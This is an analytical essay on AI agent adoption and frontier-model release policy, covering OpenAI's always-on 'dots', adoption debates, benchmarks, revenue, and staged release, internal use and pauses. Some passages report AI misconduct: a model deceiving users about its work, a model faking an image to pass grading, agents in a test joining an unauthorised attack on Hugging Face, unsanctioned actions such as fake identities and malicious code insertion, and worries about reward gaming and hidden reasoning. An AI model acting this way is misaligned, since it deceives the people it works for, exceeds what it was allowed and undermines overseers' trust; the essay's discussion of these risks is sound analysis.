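Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), users decide which actions a dot may take alone, which need their approval and which are forbidden. When it has no assignment, a dot uses read-only connections to look for useful things to do. For example, it might notice an unsent invoice and prepare it for approval. Large companies can also get specialist dots. Business Today's *OpenAI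 introduces Dots* reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft so that administrators can manage them in Agent 365, Microsoft's tool for governing agents.

The journalist Casey Newton, who runs the newsletter Platformer, tried a dot on his own office work. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the dot turned down a radio request that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy, and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped fill in an insurance form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Nobody had prepared Newton's files, but he could grant every permission himself and would notice if the dot got something wrong.

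The same article reports that Altman and other executives took pains to assure customers that dots would run on the original Astra. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra had regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Such deception is worse in an agent that works unattended, because the user often has only the agent's own account of its work.

Dots were at first limited to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and to large companies whose administrators turned on a trial version. In *Dots opens up*, Altman told Ortiz (2026) that dots needed a lot of computing and that a small rollout would help OpenAI learn how people used them. OpenAI tested dots with some Plus subscribers in November. On 2 December it opened them to all Plus subscribers and extended them to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which it said more efficient models had made possible. OpenAI's *Bringing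 dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots are now on by default for Enterprise customers, nine weeks after the launch, whereas administrators previously had to turn them on.

Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that users can't delete individual memories from a dot and have to delete the whole dot instead. That would be awkward for a company that must remove one client's data on request.

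### The remote-worker argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for fast adoption in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argued that weaker models take a lot of tedious work to integrate, since each company has to build software around them and change its processes. A sufficiently capable model would need little of this work. It would join a company like a new remote employee, use the same programs as everyone else, message its colleagues and work on a project for weeks.

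Aschenbrenner concluded that integration is so slow that companies may still be struggling with the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrives. Much of the economic value of AI could then appear in a jump, because companies would skip the rest of that integration work.

The argument has some force because companies already have procedures for opening a new employee's accounts, explaining the work and limiting what the employee may sign. These procedures usually take weeks rather than years. The model also has experience that a new employee would lack.

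OpenAI told business customers that Astra could work in their existing programs "from day one", whereas most AI systems require them to prepare data, redesign workflows and build custom connections. OpenAI staff said that the company's developer and marketing teams had used Astra and Codex to turn three hours of footage from several cameras into a finished video, and that its engineers had used Astra to find a memory problem that was slowing down Codex in a test environment.

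OpenAI is not a typical employer, though, and its other products suggest that adoption elsewhere will be slower. When it introduced Presence, a product for running agents in customer service and internal work, OpenAI wrote that making agents reliable enough for high-value work "requires more than a model". It also takes testing, rules for when to involve a person, and experts who adjust the agent as policies change.

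The comparison between an agent and an employee is weakest on responsibility. A company can discipline an employee who ignores instructions, and a professional such as an accountant can lose her licence. If an agent makes the same mistake, the company bears nearly all the consequences.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Both transformed the economy, but over decades and through choices that people and institutions made.

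They separate four steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods and better models. Developers turn these into products, which individuals and companies then adopt. Adoption spreads through the economy as organisations change how they work. Each step moves at its own speed, so a company can release a model to a billion people overnight before any organisation has changed how it works.

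The electrification of factories is the standard example. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which also meant retraining workers and managers. This took decades, although the motors worked well much earlier.

A faster worker may change little when most of the time goes to other steps. Suppose a contract takes ten days, two for drafting and eight for reviews and signatures. If a model drafts it instantly, the contract still takes eight days, a saving of one fifth. To save more, the company has to change who reviews contracts and why, and those reviews may exist because of a past lawsuit.

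Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption most where errors do the most harm. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the health records company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Developers often can't find such problems without trying the system in real use, and they have to do that slowly when lives are at stake.

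"AI as Normal Technology" questions evidence of rapid uptake that counts users without measuring how much they use AI. It cites a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The paper argues that companies will automate more and more tasks while people spend more of their time directing and checking AI.

The weak point in this account is its reliance on history. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't help redesign the factory, a model might well read a company's procedures, propose better ones and write the software to carry them out. That would shorten the reorganisation, but somebody with authority would still have to accept the new procedures and take responsibility for them.

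### Freelance projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests fairly directly whether an agent can do a remote worker's job. It uses 240 real freelance projects, together worth $144,000, in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. One project requires a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic bathroom images, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. People compare the agent's files with a paid professional's (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

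| Agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent when the index began | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last two results come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The figure for Fable 5 covers only 218 projects, because the government's export ban interrupted the testing. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

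The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, and the practical change may be larger than that. A client can try the model first and hire a freelancer if the result isn't good enough. With an average project worth $600, the attempt saves money if running the model and checking its work cost less than:

> automation rate × $600

At 2.5%, that limit is $15, which wouldn't pay a professional to open the files. It is about $126 for Astra and $248 for Fable 5.2, so for many projects the attempt becomes worth making. (This assumes that the model is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheap ones.)

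Checking the work is the larger difficulty. The Decoder reports that AI judges rated GPT-5.5's work almost three times too generously. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed, and a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice. A client who uses Fable 5.2 would still receive substandard work on nearly six projects in ten, and would need someone skilled enough to identify those projects.

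Freelance projects also come with a brief and a clear end, whereas employees have to find out what the organisation already knows and fit their work to what colleagues are doing. Epoch AI gave models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including these two successors, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

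A model that earns two-thirds of the marks can be very useful to someone who completes the rest of the work. But it isn't yet the drop-in worker that Aschenbrenner's argument describes, so slow adoption of Astra wouldn't refute him. He could reply that companies are waiting for a model that needs less supervision.

### Use, profits and revenue

American businesses use AI widely in some industries but little in most. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

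Profits have changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same as before. Productivity has not jumped either. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its two-year range, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026).

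These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but they provide almost no information about Astra, because McKinsey published its survey before the launch and Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of the third quarter. They are better read as a baseline for any rapid change.

Revenue responds sooner. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports OpenAI revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter, up nearly 50% on the second. Annualised revenue, which projects the current rate of sales over a full year, helps show how much of this growth Astra might explain. OpenAI told investors in September that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Brockman said it had risen 70% during the quarter, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada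 crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026), so it must have been about $29 billion at the end of June. It had already passed $40 billion in August, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026).

At least half of the increase therefore came before anyone could buy Astra. Brockman credited GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, both from July. The rest, up to $10 billion in about a month, coincided with the launch, but also with price cuts and the continued spread of Codex. A chip shortage may also have hidden some demand, since OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan for most of September.

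Revenue seems to have grown mainly because customers spent more. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts ChatGPT's paying users at about 100 million, up only slightly on the previous quarter. Over the same period, annualised revenue from business customers doubled, and these customers now account for most of OpenAI's sales. This would fit with existing business customers giving the model larger tasks.

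*The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, describes a similar pattern among people on individual plans. Six months after signing up, they sent about 50% more messages a day than in their first month and had tried twice as many kinds of task. People take months to find uses for the product even when they don't need anyone's permission to use it.

### Why some software teams moved so fast

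The clearest examples of rapid change come from programming. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude completed the move in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer did most of that work with a team's support and that the AI bill was about $120,000. It estimates that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

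Rewriting old software suits agents unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one should do. Engineers can run both versions on the same tests and let the agent correct its own mistakes, whereas lawyers have no such tests for contracts. All the material is text that the agent can read and change. The old version also keeps running until the new one is ready, so errors during the work don't harm customers.

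Organisation mattered as much, because a small team owned the program and could decide to replace it, and users of the finished product didn't have to change their habits. The companies were also unusual, since GitHub sells AI programming tools and Anthropic bought Bun in 2025.

Similar conditions exist in some office work. OpenAI describes an agent in Slack that resolves about 45% of an IT department's support tickets and passes exceptions to people. Many such requests are repetitive and covered by written policies, and employees quickly report failures, such as a password that still doesn't work. Fast adoption in such departments is compatible with both positions, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to detect.

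### Which figures would move first

If the remote-worker argument is right, freelance markets should change before companies do. A client who buys a logo or a data analysis can switch to a model for the next project without reorganising anything. Prices and the number of jobs posted should fall within months of a model becoming good enough, starting with work that clients can check quickly.

Inside companies, the first sign would be a rise in the amount of work agents do per employee. Friar reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. That ratio measures effort rather than results, and few employers are as ready to use agents as OpenAI. One day of agent work for every day of human work at an ordinary insurer would be much stronger evidence that the model was spreading through workplaces. Companies would also let agents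 do more without approval. OpenAI could measure this from the companies' settings but has not reported it.

If the fast view is right, national surveys would show it next. The share of employees using AI daily, 16% in Gallup's survey, should climb steeply over a few quarters, and the Census figure should rise outside computing and publishing. Profit and productivity would probably still change last, because a company that brings in agents pays for them while also paying its existing staff. Flat profits in 2027 would therefore be weaker evidence against rapid adoption than flat daily use, since employees with access can change how often they use AI within a week.

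## Is it safer to release the model or to hold it back?

An attacker can start using a new model the day it goes on sale, while an employer may take months to adopt it. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the model to itself. Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating in November 2026 whether future frontier models should be for internal use only, and whether the companies should go on training new ones at all, according to Daily Sabah.

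A developer can release the model in stages, keep it for its own work, or stop training stronger models until it knows how to control them. Each policy deals with different dangers. Some grow with the number of users, some exist as soon as the model runs anywhere, and some depend on what competitors do.

### The argument from time

The best argument for staged release is based on how fast AI abilities spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. She writes that a high-end gaming chip can often do what took a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier. Governments can track the few clusters able to train the best model, but they can't track every computer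 able to run a model with a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, because smaller and smaller computers will be enough.

Toner calls the interval between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". During this time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it, and much of that work doesn't involve AI. Power and water companies can rework their security. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can stockpile protective equipment or build the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

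*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent. Controlling what developers build gets harder as their number grows, and it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that restricting access relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. A buffer is worth very little if nobody uses it, and the essay acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience.

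A developer could give the world time to prepare by publishing a warning without releasing the model, but outsiders couldn't try the model they were preparing for. A staged release lets defenders use the model early, and the developer can see how people misuse the model while it's still possible to withdraw access.

### How long the buffer lasts

The buffer starts when outsiders learn of an ability and ends when anyone can get it without effective safeguards:

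> buffer = date of wide, unguarded availability − date of public warning

Holding the model back can still help after a second American company catches up, provided that company guards its model too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in November, Amodei estimated that the top American developers seldom lead one another by more than a few months, or the best Chinese models by more than six months to a year. The lead over China matters more here, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

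If a Chinese developer published an equal model as soon as it had one, the buffer for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, would end between October 2026 and April 2027. The buffer for Astra, counted from OpenAI's warning on 7 August, would end between February and August 2027. These dates are rough, because Amodei was giving a chief executive's judgement about models in general, and a Chinese company might keep its best model on its own servers instead of publishing it, as American companies do.

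Six to 12 months is probably enough time for a company like Mozilla to fix its software's flaws, but it looks too short for volunteers. Between late May and September, open-source maintainers fixed only 324 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, even by Anthropic's higher count. At that pace, fixing the remaining 2,100 or so would take about two years, though some may not need fixing.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep a new ability private for some months, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people with no training. A secret internal model shortens the buffer. If a developer is six months ahead and uses its model for four months before telling anyone, roughly as OpenBrain does with Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, defenders have two months left.

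Faster AI research could lengthen or shorten the buffer. Suppose the leading developer starts to progress twice as fast. If its rivals stay at the old speed, they take longer to match each new ability, so the buffer grows. If they speed up equally, a gap that used to take them six to 12 months to close takes three to six. In both cases, defenders face new dangers twice as often. Toner is fairly pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive at once.

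Rivals can also shorten the buffer by distilling a released model, which means training their own model on its answers. They gain part of its ability without doing the research, and their model may not have the original's safeguards. This risk grows with access because more customers mean more accounts through which someone could collect answers.

If someone stole the weights, the buffer would end at once for the thief. Withholding a model from customers doesn't prevent this, because the weights are still on machines that the company's staff use. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei has called for stronger protection against both theft and unauthorised distillation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has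 dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. That is a lot of progress, but it also suggests that Anthropic had a lot to fix, and many people would like to steal its weights.

Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to a model that acts on its own, because they have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines smarter than people.

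### Keeping the model inside the company

Holding a model back keeps customers from misusing it and rivals from distilling it. The public can still benefit from the model's work. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. A company could also have its model look for flaws in other people's software and release only the fixes. Business Today mentions a compromise under consideration, in which companies would offer their most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

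Anthropic was already doing something like this in the summer, though for more ordinary reasons. Its August risk report described a "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks and that the company had no plans to release. Staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic said it trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to sell.

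But an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. The company might still hold models back, even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

The accidents of 2026 support Anthropic's point, because they all happened in testing, without any customers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that in July about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, after some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on their own message board. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights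 AI scaling risks* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

If an in-house model writes code and generates data for the next model, a fault that nobody notices could also carry over to its successors. Fewer people are looking for such faults, because only staff and the evaluators the company admits can examine the model. By contrast, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, researchers at Amazon had already found a way past its safeguards.

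Holding the model back could also concentrate power in the company that built it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) worries that a few people operating a large computer could do what used to take thousands of experts. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which has a computer much like the one he describes. A company that kept its best model to itself could use it to compete with its own customers, or to prepare for negotiations with regulators who had nothing comparable.

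The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, made this objection in a public argument with Amodei. He wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself considers it "too powerful to centralize" (Fortune (2026)). Releasing a model through a server only partly addresses his concern, because the company still controls access and may be holding back a stronger model.

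### What METR found inside Anthropic

The fullest outside look at a company's unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, the evaluators studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI.

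The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of it to AI and saw no significant bottleneck to further progress.

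In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure is hard to compare with a 1.9-fold speed-up of the whole company, because people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and even a real gain in their own work wouldn't shorten the experiments they have to wait for. Humans also remain in control of the research. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

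Most of this was invisible from outside. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic had finished training three of those models between July and October. He argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who knew only the public models could have held that view.

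In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic may not have intended to mislead anyone, but without METR, the public would have had only the company's milder account of models that nobody else could test.

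Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. He has a point, since a roadmap would shorten the adaptation buffer. But the secrecy that protects Anthropic's lead also limits outside scrutiny, and Anthropic itself decided how much to disclose.

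### The case for stopping

The main worries about control among Axios' sources were that reinforcement learning can teach models to game their rewards and that models increasingly hide their reasoning. If developers keep making models smarter, one researcher said, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*).

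If that is right, staged release loses much of its value. A developer widens access because the model behaved well with the first users, but that is weak evidence of safety if the model can detect when people are watching. Internal tests have the same weakness. The only sure way to avoid a model that nobody can control is not to train it. Pachocki, whose job is to build such models, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

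Stopping would give up less than it first seems, because everyone could keep using existing models. Researchers could also keep studying those models, which Amodei called an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

It is hard to say how many employees want to stop, because the Axios sources are anonymous and two dozen people are a small share of two large companies. Many more employees have supported something much weaker than a halt. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune (2026)).

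In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because the benefits are great. He also thinks AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against dangerous AI built by others.

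The defence argument depends on which other developers stop. If every leading developer stopped, attackers could at most catch up with today's best models, which defenders would already have had for months. If only the American companies stopped, by Amodei's own estimate Chinese developers would catch up within about a year and could then pull ahead.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a well-known problem in game theory. Two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing gives a company an advantage if its competitor slows down and keeps it from falling behind if its competitor races, so both end up racing. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, gave much the same explanation, saying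 that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026).

The comparison leaves out the danger that a company's own model poses to the company. If winning the race means owning a system that escapes control, racing may be worse than losing, and a company that believes this has reason to pause even if its rivals don't. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn show that companies can bear short ones. Longer pauses soon become harder to bear because the leads are so small. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that Amodei estimates.

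A binding agreement would remove the reward for racing while others slow down. But competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, as Felstead (2026) warned when Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause. The companies would also need a way to check on one another. Training is easier to check than misuse, because the biggest training runs still need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are much harder to hide than a gaming computer. Toner, who opposes long-term restrictions on access, thinks chip controls are more realistic for this purpose.

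### Limits short of a stop

In November, both companies' leaders proposed something between full speed and a halt. Pachocki's version, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would limit how capable a model may become. It relies on a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular uses:

> log-perplexity = the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next

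A lower score means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. That looks like a small gain for such a large change in ability. Pachocki expects another set of transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

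He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a method to replace reading a model's written reasoning. One advantage is that the limit would apply however a company made its progress, including by having AI do the research.

However, perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from later training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between. Companies also test on different text, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki acknowledges both problems and would use other measurements as well. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*,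 he did not set a first limit or a date.

Amodei would instead limit speed by delaying the use of new models to build their successors. Anthropic must now wait 14 days before using its newest frontier models for research on their successors, except for safety work, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training its internal Model 2 in July and that model's successor in August or September. After a 14-day wait, Anthropic could still have used Model 2 to help develop the successor, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would probably have lasted until the successor was finished, so people would have had to do more of that work.

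The exception for safety work may be hard to police. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with progress in general. Training from human feedback, for example, is an alignment method that was also key to building the first AI assistants.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. It is continuing smaller-scale research. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become.

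These proposals drew objections from opposite sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wants officials to have a kill switch over AI without explaining who would control the officials. He also expects such rules to favour companies that can afford many lawyers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports regulation but objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading by example. The company stays at the front to set that example, which pushes its rivals to build stronger models as well as to adopt better safety practices. Google has launched four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Voluntary limits apply only to the companies that choose them, and Amodei agrees that only a law would bind the rest.

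### Which risks each policy changes

The three policies affect the main risks differently:

| Risk | Depends mostly on | Staged release | Internal use only | No stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Number of users | Low at first, then grows | Nearly none | Stays at the level of today's models |
| Distillation by rivals | Outside access | Grows with access | Nearly none | Only from today's models |
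| Theft of weights | The model existing | Possible | Possible | Nothing stronger to steal |
| Harmful actions by the model itself | The model running with tools | Possible inside and outside the company | Possible inside the company, and may spread | No added risk from stronger models |
| Concentration of power | How few people have access | Reduced, but the developer keeps control | Worst | Stays roughly as it is |
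| A careless rival's model | Competitors' choices | Defenders have time to practise | Outsiders are less prepared | Rival may take the lead unless it stops too |

The risk of misuse depends heavily on how many people have access at each stage. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a serious attack. The expected number of attackers would be 0.002 among 2,000 vetted organisations with one user each, and 100 among the roughly 100 million people who pay for ChatGPT. Keeping the model in-house would be only slightly safer than releasing it to the vetted organisations, and it would deprive defenders of the model.

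Withholding a model also helps only until an equally capable open-weight model exists, because attackers can then use that one instead. If others will soon have the same ability, it therefore seems safer to announce the model, give it to defenders and widen access step by step than to keep it secret. This assumes that the safeguards keep most attackers from using the model in the meantime.

None of that helps if the model itself is the problem. Limiting customers wouldn't make a deceptive model honest, and waiting reduces the danger only if researchers learn something about how to control it. The company would have to stop using the model too, or at least keep it away from tools and networks. A safety review just before public release is too late, because staff may have been running the model for months by then. OpenAI's newer rule requires a review before a model moves from research to staff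 use. That timing is better, but the rule still doesn't cover the earlier training and testing, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
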